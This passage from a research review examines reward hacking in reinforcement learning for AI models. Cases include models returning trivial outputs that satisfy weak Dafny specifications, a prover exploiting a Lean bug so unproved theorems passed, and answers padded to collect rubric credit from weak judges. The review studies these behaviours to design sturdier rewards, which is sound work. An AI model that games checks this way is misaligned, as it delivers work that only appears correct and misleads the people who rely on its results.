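```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. Zero is not negative, so the program verifies, even though it is wrong for every x except 0. A second line, `ensures y == x || y == -x`, would fix the specification. For x = 5, the result would then have to be 5 or −5, and the first line rules out −5.

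Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that turned out to include specifications this weak. The tasks were programming exercises that an earlier project had translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each gave the model a plain-language description, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. A program that verified earned 1, one that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The reward was also 0 if the model changed the specification or used a command that switches verification off.

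The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. The average includes credit for compiling, so a value of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

Tan then read the outputs for five validation tasks, recorded at regular points in training. They had become short and repetitive, and many did not solve the exercise. One task was a calculation about packing cowbells, but its postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of farmland left after building roads, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The model also increasingly used standard templates that compiled but did not verify, which earned the 0.1 reward.

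Tan calls both behaviours specification hacking, but they are different errors. The cowbell program gives wrong answers, so rewarding it is a false acceptance. The farmland program gives the right answer for every valid input, so it is a failure only if the purpose was to teach the model to work out the formula, which the reward did not measure. Neither program broke the rules against cheating, because neither changed the specification. Only five tasks were examined, so there is no estimate of how much of the rise in reward came from either behaviour.

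To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Only 196 of the 677 exercises from the original source remained, and tasks from other sources brought the filtered set to 1,149. On this set, the same 7-billion-parameter model peaked at an average reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of the drop from the earlier run must come from harder tasks and a new output format, not just from closing loopholes.

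A second run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and allowed four attempts per task, showing the model Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of validation tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract instead gives the starting figure as 9.7%, which is the smaller model's final average reward on a single attempt. Compiling alone earns a reward of 0.1, so a model could average 0.097 if almost all its programs compiled and none verified.

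The larger model improved mostly in its first attempts. Of 320 recorded validation episodes, 87 succeeded on the first attempt and only 3 after an earlier failure. In the training records, just over half of the episodes that began with a failure went on to produce empty or nearly empty answers.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

In Tan's experiments, the model wrote a program for a fixed specification. Re:Form and a later system, SpecRL, reverse the task, giving the model a working program and asking for its specification. A correct specification is one that the program meets and that rules out everything the program never does. The verifier checks only that the program meets the specification, so a model can pass by writing `ensures true`, which every program satisfies, or `requires false`, which exempts every input from the check.

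Yan and colleagues found that rewarding verification alone raised the share of specifications that verified, while the share at least as strong as a stored reference kept falling. The model was dropping any clause that was hard to prove.

To fix this, they added another reward for specifications that match or exceed the reference, which Dafny checks by proving two implications. The new precondition must allow every input that the reference allows, so `requires false` fails unless the reference allows no inputs either. For those inputs, the new postcondition must imply the reference's postcondition, so `ensures true` fails unless the reference also guarantees nothing. With this reward, specification quality stopped falling, though the verification rate was slightly lower.

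The full method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's verification rate from 8.3% to 14.0% on 300 programs built by chaining several functions together. Claude, which had written the reference specifications, scored 2.7%. Relying on model-written references is a drawback, because a specification that matches a weak reference still receives the full reward.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the reference with tests of the specification itself. They run the program on an input, record the output, and then change the output to something the program would not return. A good specification should reject the altered pair. Take a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty:

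| Input | Real output | Altered output | "At least every element", non-empty lists only | The same, and "an element of the list" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | allows | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | allows | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | −1 | 99 | allows | allows |

Both specifications verify, but the first rejects one in four altered pairs and the second rejects three in four. SpecRL gives a reward of 0.05 for output that contains Dafny code, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more in proportion to the share of altered pairs it rejects. A specification that fails one stage earns no reward from later stages.

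On this scale, an empty but verified specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives 0 to trivial conditions such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. It also gives 0 to any output that edits the program or contains an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. If the rule against trivial conditions only matches particular wording, an equivalent such as `ensures m == m` would still earn 0.50.

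A method that searches a list for a name shows how the two rewards differ. The reference specification required only that a match exist whenever the method returns true, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. This specification rejected 2 of 8 altered pairs. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added the requirement that the result be true if the first item matches. The resulting specification was stronger than the reference and earned full reward, but it rejected only 5 pairs. The SpecRL model's specification required the result to be true exactly when a match exists, and it rejected all 8.

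Huang and colleagues compared the rewards on 232 programs that none of the models had trained on. All the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoint and had eight attempts at each program.

| Training | Programs verified | Altered pairs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.21% | 21.35% | 6.47% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 14.22% | 19.98% | 7.76% |
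| SpecRL reward | 16.81% | 27.00% | 9.05% |

SpecRL did best on every measure, but its lead over the Re:Form-style reward in programs verified is only six. The share of pairs rejected (middle column) is higher than the share of programs verified, so it must include specifications that the program does not provably meet.

A specification can easily reject altered pairs if it doesn't have to be true. For example, `ensures false` rejects all of them. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the reward for verification, the share of pairs rejected on a single attempt rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. Removing the altered pairs instead of the verification reward lowered the share rejected to 19.11%.

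Both methods take the program as the standard, so if it has a bug, the best possible specification describes that bug precisely. To account for intent, Yan and colleagues propose deriving one specification from the program and another from the plain-language request, then checking that the two agree. Their experiments cover only the first of these steps.

### Theorems that are too easy or impossible to prove

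Formal statements in Lean benchmarks also sometimes differ from what was intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 findings. This total is not a count of faulty theorems, because several versions contain the same problems, one theorem can set off several checks, and many findings are only warnings, for example about a division where the tool could not prove that the denominator isn't zero. A computer-checked certificate backs 398 of the findings. Of these, 208 are in ProverBench, and most of those 208 appear to be axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a solver can cite.

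Some faults make a theorem too easy to prove. In one problem, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ for every positive integer n, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits "positive". In Lean's library, 0 has no divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is empty and the assumption becomes 0 = 2⁰, or 0 = 1. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a valid proof can derive the conclusion from 0 = 1 without using the intended mathematics. In milder cases, the translation keeps an inequality but omits the question of when the two sides are equal.

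Other faults make a theorem impossible to prove. In one competition problem, contestants are given 997 points in a plane, with the midpoint of every pair marked, and must prove that there are at least 1,991 marked points. An early Lean version omitted the condition that the 997 points are distinct. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false.

These faults shift scores in opposite directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores. A benchmark with both faults can have a plausible average score that hides them.

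In training, an impossible statement would mostly waste samples, since every proof fails. A statement that is too easy would do more harm, because the model would be rewarded for proving the wrong thing. Contradictory assumptions seem the most dangerous, since a model that learned to look for contradictions could exploit them in many problems. The audit did not include training on the faulty statements, so these effects are predictions. In actual use, however, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved a weaker version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the proof turned out to be trivial.

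A solver can detect contradictory assumptions directly. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to translate questions into formulas for the Z3 solver. They count a claim as following from the assumptions only if the assumptions are consistent on their own and become inconsistent when the claim's negation is added. Without the first condition, every claim would count as following from contradictory assumptions.

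They use this kind of checking to choose examples for the model to imitate, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. An example must reach the known answer and include a nontrivial formula that draws on the question's content. With this training and a further stage that contrasts good examples with bad ones, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 85.6% to 97.0% across 37 benchmarks. The consistency check can't catch a coherent translation of the wrong problem. Comparing the result with the known answer catches some of these errors, but a wrong translation can also give the right answer by luck.

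### Proofs that Lean never checked

A faithful statement is still not enough if the software around the kernel has a bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues document such a bug, which affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained with reinforcement learning. Two of these proofs were for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

The proofs used `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem to finish the current step. In versions before 4.20.0, the command could leave a placeholder instead of a proof without recording an error. Lean normally warns about the placeholder when it adds the finished theorem to its records. But the generated proofs also triggered a second problem, a mismatch in the levels Lean uses to organise types by size. Lean then stopped before the theorem reached the kernel, so the warning never appeared and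 the output looked like a success, even though the theorem was unproved.

The audit presents this as evidence that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Both Putnam proofs convert ordinary finite numbers into Lean's cardinal numbers, which are designed for infinite sets. This unusual step triggered the second problem, and its repetition suggests a learned habit. But three finished proofs don't show how often the pattern occurred during training or whether reward made it more common, so the case establishes that a trained model used the bug but not that it learned to do so in training.

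Lean has other ways to accept a result that its kernel has not fully checked. The command `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler to carry out a calculation, and compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements. The usual placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, lets later proofs cite the unproved statement. A training system that checks only whether Lean reports an error can reward proofs that use these commands. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, so the system can reject any proof that relies on unexpected ones.

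### Plans that work in familiar domains

Planning problems usually come in PDDL, a standard language that describes what actions exist, when each is possible and what each changes. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL's verdicts to train Qwen3-1.7B on ten planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods by truck. The model first spent one pass through the data imitating the plans of a conventional planner. It then had one pass of reinforcement learning with three sampled plans per problem and these rewards:

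| VAL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan works and reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| The plan is well formed but misses the goal | +0.1 |
| A syntax error or other failure | 0.0 |
| An action's precondition is not met | −0.1 |

In the last two rows, a plan that VAL can't read strangely scores higher than a readable plan with one impossible action, which may need only a small repair. The difference is only 0.1, but GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation. If one of three plans is unreadable and the other two each contain an impossible action, the unreadable one gets an advantage of +1.41 and the others get −0.71. If the unreadable plan were replaced by one that does harmless things without reaching the goal, that plan would also get +1.41.

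The results show no sign that the model learned to write unreadable plans. Its early training on good plans probably made syntax errors rare, so the faulty ordering would have had little effect.

On new problems from the ten familiar domains, the share of valid plans rose from 51.9% after the first pass to 78.1% after reinforcement learning. Three passes of imitation gave 72.2% with the same compact plan format and 82.9% with the standard one. VAL's reward therefore made up for much of the compact format's disadvantage, but did not beat the best imitation result. Reinforcement learning also took about five times as long per pass. Results varied widely between domains. Reinforcement learning scored 92% on stacking blocks, compared with 4% for three passes of imitation in the compact format, but only 14% on parking cars, compared with 62%.

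None of the gains carried over to new domains. Every version of the model, with or without reinforcement learning, solved 0 of 500 problems from two domains absent from training. The plans were mostly well formed and seldom broke an action's preconditions, but they went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The +0.1 reward would encourage this behaviour, but it can't be the main cause, because the models trained only by imitation behaved the same way. VAL judged all of these plans correctly. An accurate reward ensures that training reinforces the right outputs on the training problems, but the model may still learn habits that fit those problems instead of a general skill. The study covers one small model and one run of each version, so larger models or more varied training might do better.

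### Compilers and bounded equivalence

A compiler's optimiser rewrites code to run faster without changing what it does, so the original code can serve as the specification and nobody has to write one. Alive2 checks the rewritten code against the original for LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. As Liao and colleagues explain, its rule is slightly looser than equality. The new version must return the same result wherever the original's result is well defined, but it may do anything where the original does something the language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero.

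Alive2 checks a loop by writing out its iterations up to a fixed limit. If the limit is eight, it accepts a faulty rewrite that first goes wrong in the ninth iteration. A higher limit catches more errors but makes the check slower and more likely to time out. Alive2 also checks only one number size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. Checking a single size is less of a problem for a training reward, which is computed for a particular piece of code with its sizes already fixed, than for a rewrite rule meant for general use in the compiler.

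Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, built Alive2's verdict into a GRPO reward for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's task was to replace short sequences of instructions with cheaper ones, as an existing LLVM component called InstCombine does. The reward for an output is

$$r = t\,\bigl(1 + a(1+m)\bigr) + b$$

where t is 1 if the output has the requested format, a is 1 if Alive2 finds it equivalent to the original, and m is 1 if it matches InstCombine's version exactly. The last term, b, measures how similar its text is to that version, from 0 to 1. An output in the right format earns 1 + b if it fails the equivalence check, 2 + b if it passes, and 4 if it is also an exact match. Since b is never above 1, a failed output can't outscore one that passes. The similarity term still gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails.

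The reward has two weaknesses of its own. Because a is either 0 or 1, a correct rewrite presumably gets the lower score if Alive2 times out. And the simplest way to pass the equivalence check is to leave the program unchanged, just as returning 0 satisfied the cowbell task. The bonus for matching InstCombine discourages this at first, but it also favours copying InstCombine over finding a better optimisation. A later stage of training replaces the bonus for exact matches with a reward for faster code.

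Before training, the model produced new, correct code less than 20% of the time, and its changes made programs only 0.2% faster. Afterwards, 90% of its outputs passed Alive2, and programs ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine, which the model beat in 20% of cases. Reinforcement learning was not solely responsible for these gains. Applying GRPO directly often failed because so few early attempts passed, so Fang and colleagues first trained the model on examples of its own mistakes, together with Alive2's explanations and the corrected code. In use, the system can keep the original code whenever Alive2 does not approve a rewrite, so a false rejection only means missing a possible speedup.

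A full proof removes the limit on loops. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, asked AI agents to write faster versions of 189 Lean functions and to prove that each returns the same result as the original on every input. The agents succeeded for 156. In one case, an agent replaced a search that repeatedly solved the same subproblems with a method that stores their answers. The median speedup was about 12%.

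The study did not use these proofs as a training reward, but Ye and colleagues argue that they are suitable for one, because a hand-written specification that omits some behaviour can be hacked in the same way as a weak test. Requiring a new program to match an existing one omits nothing about the results the program returns, but it also means the new version must reproduce any bugs in the old one. In this study, the method covers only functions whose effects Lean can describe, which excludes those that read files or call code written in other languages.

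## Rubrics and model judges in medicine and science

A formal checker needs a formal specification, and nobody can write one for a good answer to a patient's question. Trainers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. Experts sometimes write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. In other datasets a model writes them.

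### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion k a weight wₖ, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. With gₖ equal to 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

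Suppose a rubric for a question about anaemia in pregnancy gives 5 points for explaining the cause, 3 for listing at least three symptoms, 2 for advising a visit to a doctor and −5 for recommending a dangerous dose of iron. The scoring counts avoiding the dangerous dose as 5 points earned. An answer that explains the cause, lists two symptoms, advises seeing a doctor and recommends no dangerous dose therefore scores (5 + 2 + 5) / 15 = 0.80, while a blank answer scores 5 / 15 = 0.33.

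This reward can be wrong because of a judge error or a rubric error. If the judge counts two symptoms as three, it misapplies a correct criterion and gives the answer 1.0. A rubric error occurs if the answer also claims that anaemia in pregnancy is always harmless. Even a perfect judge would still give it 0.80, because no criterion covers that claim.

Wang and colleagues treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and define reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. The bias term includes both the judge's mistakes and flaws in the criteria, so the definition can be used to detect hacking but not to decide whether to replace the judge or rewrite the criteria.

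### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same criteria, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore comes from the judges and not the rubric.

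Every 25 steps, the model answered 300 held-out prompts. A criterion counted as newly credited if the training judge marked it as met at one check but not at the one before. The credit counted as wrong if all three panel members marked the criterion as not met. For example, if the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, 40% of the new credit is wrong.

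| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of credit that is false could rise without any new exploitation, if real improvement slows while the judge keeps giving false credit at the same rate. HealthBench provides a separate check, using physicians' criteria and a different model as grader. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak medical judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak judge therefore helped at first, but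 later training undid about a fifth of the gain. The weak judge's own reward did not reveal this decline, because it kept rising almost to the end.

The wrong share also rose by about 25 points when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak medical judge, so small model size doesn't explain the result.

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The strong training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

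The researchers used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion, such as giving two examples when the criterion required three. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might prevent many errors of the first kind with either judge, although the study didn't test this.

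### Higher marks for worse answers

To look for rubric errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on medicine with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

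| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The criteria help to explain this. The rubric gave 90.2% of its total weight to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Each extra sentence might meet a criterion, and the rubric rarely penalised irrelevant or false ones.

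Another measurement suggests why the model padded its answers. When the researchers put the medical criteria in the untrained model's prompt, its answers scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the criteria in the prompt, no version trained with the weak judge scored above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when its prompt included them. The training prompts left them out, so covering as many points as possible was a sensible way to raise the reward.

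The 78.4% figure partly reflects how the researchers instructed the judges. For the comparison without a rubric, they told the judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Longer answers contained more false claims, but among answers to the same prompt, meeting more of the content criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false. A reader who cares more about coverage than length might prefer the untrained model less often.

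The preference for the untrained model's answers was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions. Excluding ties, a majority of the panel preferred them on 57% of prompts, compared with 82% on the study's own medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But the model never trained on those criteria, and the judges in this comparison never saw them, so a difference in the questions is a more likely explanation. Answers also lengthened less on HealthBench.

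The study ran each setting once and did not retrain with different criteria, so it doesn't prove that the missing penalties caused the decline. Other experiments did change the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writer had them. In another study they cite, reversing the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, but leaving some out did only moderate harm.

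*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that removes a random subset of criteria from each medical or science rubric at each training step. It removes the same criteria for every answer in a group so that the rewards stay comparable. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and made the rubric harder to exploit, as measured by a stronger judge. However, the method can't add penalties that were missing from the original rubric.

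### Averaging a checklist

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately, using prompts with requirements that a program can check exactly, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. In its method, Soft-RLVR, one model turns each prompt into a checklist, a judge answers yes or no for each item, and the reward is the share of yes answers. Training never uses the program's exact rules, which serve only as the reference for measuring errors.

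Averaging reduces random error. If a judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict on the whole answer. The drawback is that incomplete answers earn partial credit.

The measured error rates show how these effects trade off. When GPT-OSS-20B gave one verdict on the whole answer, it accepted 47.7% of correct answers and 33.8% of wrong ones, so J was 0.14. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87.3% of the requirements that were met and 28.3% of those that were not, so J was 0.59. With three requirements, the average score is 0.87 for a fully correct answer and 0.68 for an answer that misses one. This gap of 0.20 is about as large as the standard deviation of the score. For the single verdict, the gap is 0.14 and the standard deviation is nearly 0.5.

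Longer checklists weaken the signal, because missing one of K items lowers the expected score by only J/K. With seven items, the gap shrinks to 0.08 and the standard deviation to about 0.13. The signal is still clearer than that from the single verdict, provided the errors are independent.

Soft-RLVR trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a judge model that checked answers against a checklist. After 500 steps, the model's score on IFEval, which tests instructions that exact rules can check, had risen from 73.9 to 84.2 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0 with GPT-OSS-120B. Training on the exact rules gave 88.9. When the judge gave a single verdict on the whole answer instead, the score was 80.8 with the smaller judge and 85.6 with the larger one, so the checklist did better with the smaller judge but slightly worse with the larger one.

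Dash and colleagues then varied the checklist and the judge independently. The table shows IFEval scores after 200 steps. Training on the exact rules, which removes both kinds of error, gave a score of 87.2.

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true requirements | 85.9 | 86.6 |

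On this task, correcting the checklist improved results more than correcting the judge. With the larger judge, replacing DeepSeek R1's checklist with the true requirements gained 2.6 points, and removing the remaining judge error gained 0.6. With the smaller judge, the gains were 3.5 and 1.3 points. The relative gains may differ in medicine, which has no list of true requirements to compare with and whose criteria are harder to judge than a word limit.

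The method also needs a judge better than the model it trains. The score did not improve with the untrained model as a fixed judge. When the model judged itself as it trained, it learned to answer "yes" to nearly everything, and its score fell to 55.1. Adding labelled examples for the judge and a penalty on its "yes" answers prevented this collapse, but the best score was only 77.0.

### What exact checks cannot reach

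Many questions in medicine, chemistry and economics have a short correct answer, and a model judge given a reference answer can accept correct rewordings that exact matching rejects. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested this on university exam questions from 48 subjects, with reference answers of about four words. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on verdicts from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the answer was correct.

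A Qwen2.5-7B model scored 15.0% before training, 24.2% after training with exact matching and 31.2% after training with the judge's probability as the reward. Using the judge's yes-or-no verdict instead gave 27.3%. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching. The study doesn't isolate the cause of that fall, though false rejections are a plausible one.

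Su and colleagues compared the large judge's verdicts with human ones on 500 answers. The verdicts matched for 92.9% of the answers. Agreement was 94.2% in science and engineering (including chemistry), 93.7% in the social sciences (including economics) and 89.1% in the applied sciences (including medicine). These figures don't show whether the judge's mistakes were mainly false acceptances or false rejections.

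The large judge also graded the final test, so any error it passed on to the small judge could count as an improvement. Three multiple-choice benchmarks provide a more independent comparison. In another pair of runs, which used a different update rule, the judge's advantage over exact matching was 3.7 points on the exam questions and 2.3 points on these benchmarks, so most of the gain seems real.

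A 7-billion-parameter judge without the special training was far less reliable. The model trained on its rewards scored 10.9% with the simplest update rule, which was below its starting point, but 27.1% with GRPO. Su and colleagues say that small judges often assign correct answers very low probabilities. This could explain the difference, since GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

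Rubrics can also produce a signal where a pass-or-fail reward gives none. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues trained a model to rewrite questions as search queries, a task they chose with financial services in mind. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked the judge's scores against experts' grades before using the scores in training. Combined with a graded measure of the search results, the rubric gave unequal rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

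The combined reward improved retrieval by up to 6.7%. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't show that the experts' financial knowledge helped, and some of the gain may have come from the graded search measure. But the result suggests that experts can contribute a lot in a little time if they define the criteria and a model applies them.

### Exploited rewards in law and chemistry

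In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately built a bad legal reward that counted citations, legal terms and words but ignored whether the answer was right. A program can count these accurately, so only the criteria were at fault. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward on yes-or-no legal questions lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving properly formatted answers. Its responses grew until the length limit cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a reward for a correct or properly formatted answer.

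Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, use a more general safeguard. They always reward the right legal outcome and add one secondary reward at a time, such as one for citing statutes that exist. They regularly test the model on held-out cases, and when its score stops improving, they drop the secondary reward and return to the best earlier version. On a benchmark of Chinese court cases, this stage raised the average score from 0.767 to 0.779. The method can limit the damage from a bad criterion without anyone identifying the fault, but it needs held-out cases with trusted answers.

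In one chemistry example, fixing a weakness in the reward created another. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes training a model that designs crystals and is not a language model. The reward favoured crystals with low energy compared with known materials made from the same elements, a standard sign of stability. Where few such materials were known, the comparison was unreliable and could make a crystal look too good, so the researchers gave no reward in those cases. Such crystals then also went unpenalised, like the timeouts described earlier, and the generator drifted towards them, producing structures made of a single element. Penalising every single-element structure closed the loophole.

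One version of the repaired reward raised the share of crystals that met the benchmark's tests of stability and novelty from 13.4% to 39.3%. The reward and the benchmark share some components, including a model that estimates energy, so shared errors could account for part of the gain. The researchers also checked stability with quantum-mechanical calculations, the only test that no reward had used.

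## A domain where the true reward can be computed: access control

Access control allows a firmer check than the medical and scientific studies, which could only compare one imperfect judge with a panel of better ones. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that access rules define who can do what, on which target and under what conditions. A program can apply such rules to every possible request, so it can work out exactly which facts led to a decision.

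AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial service that uses rules of this kind to allow or deny each attempt by an AI agent to use a tool. When the rules block a request, a good log entry lists only the facts that forced the decision.

Arunkumar V and Gandhudi trained models to write these explanations. The model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, whose values can combine in 124,416 ways. Because an oracle can evaluate the rules on every combination, it can score every explanation during training, whatever reward the model is trained on.

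### Scoring an explanation

Suppose a rule set blocks any message that contains passwords and goes to a public address. It also blocks any message from an intern that contains financial data, and allows everything else. If an analyst tries to send a message at night to a public address, and it contains passwords but no financial data, the first rule blocks it.

Given the passwords and the public address, the rules would block the message whatever the other facts were. Neither fact is enough alone. Together they are a minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of facts that fixes the decision but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls this a "sufficient reason" and notes that a decision can have several.

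To score an explanation, a program lists the set E of features it mentions. Let U be the set of features that appear in any minimal sufficient reason, and let m stand for one such reason. Precision P is the share of the cited features that matter, and recall Q is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation covers:

$$P = \frac{|E\cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad Q = \max_m \frac{|E\cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad r = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

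The reward is r, minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. The table shows scores for four explanations of the blocked message, all of which name the right decision. The last three columns show other rewards the study tested, which take less compute. The sufficiency score is the share of possible requests with the cited facts that the rules would also block.

| Facts cited | Exact reward | Decision only | Sufficiency | Recall only |
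|---|---|---|---|---|
| passwords, address | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| passwords | 0.67 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| all five facts | 0.57 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sender, time | 0.00 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The three rewards that take less computation all give full marks to every correct explanation, so any explanation they reject is incorrect. Their only errors are accepting incorrect explanations, and each also gives full marks to the explanation that cites everything.

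The exact reward is slightly more lenient than its name suggests. If the analyst sends the passwords to an internal address instead, the rules allow the message for two separate reasons. One is the internal address combined with the sender's role, and the other is the internal address combined with the absence of financial data. An explanation that cites all three facts has perfect precision and recall, although it isn't minimal, since either pair is enough on its own.

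### Seven degraded rewards and an audit

Arunkumar V and Gandhudi built seven worse versions of the exact reward, each with one kind of fault. Before training, they measured the faults on prepared explanations of 60 requests. Some explanations were exact; others left out relevant facts, cited everything, cited only irrelevant facts, cited nothing or named the wrong decision.

Their main measure is selection error. Take two explanations with different true scores. The selection error is the chance that the degraded reward gives the worse one the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The four explanations above form six pairs. The decision-only reward ties on all six, which gives a selection error of 0.5. The sufficiency reward ties on one pair and gets another backwards, since it scores citing everything above citing only the passwords. Its selection error is therefore 1.5 / 6, or 0.25.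 The audit's figures were similar:

| Degraded reward | Fault | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | ignores the reasons | 0.504 |
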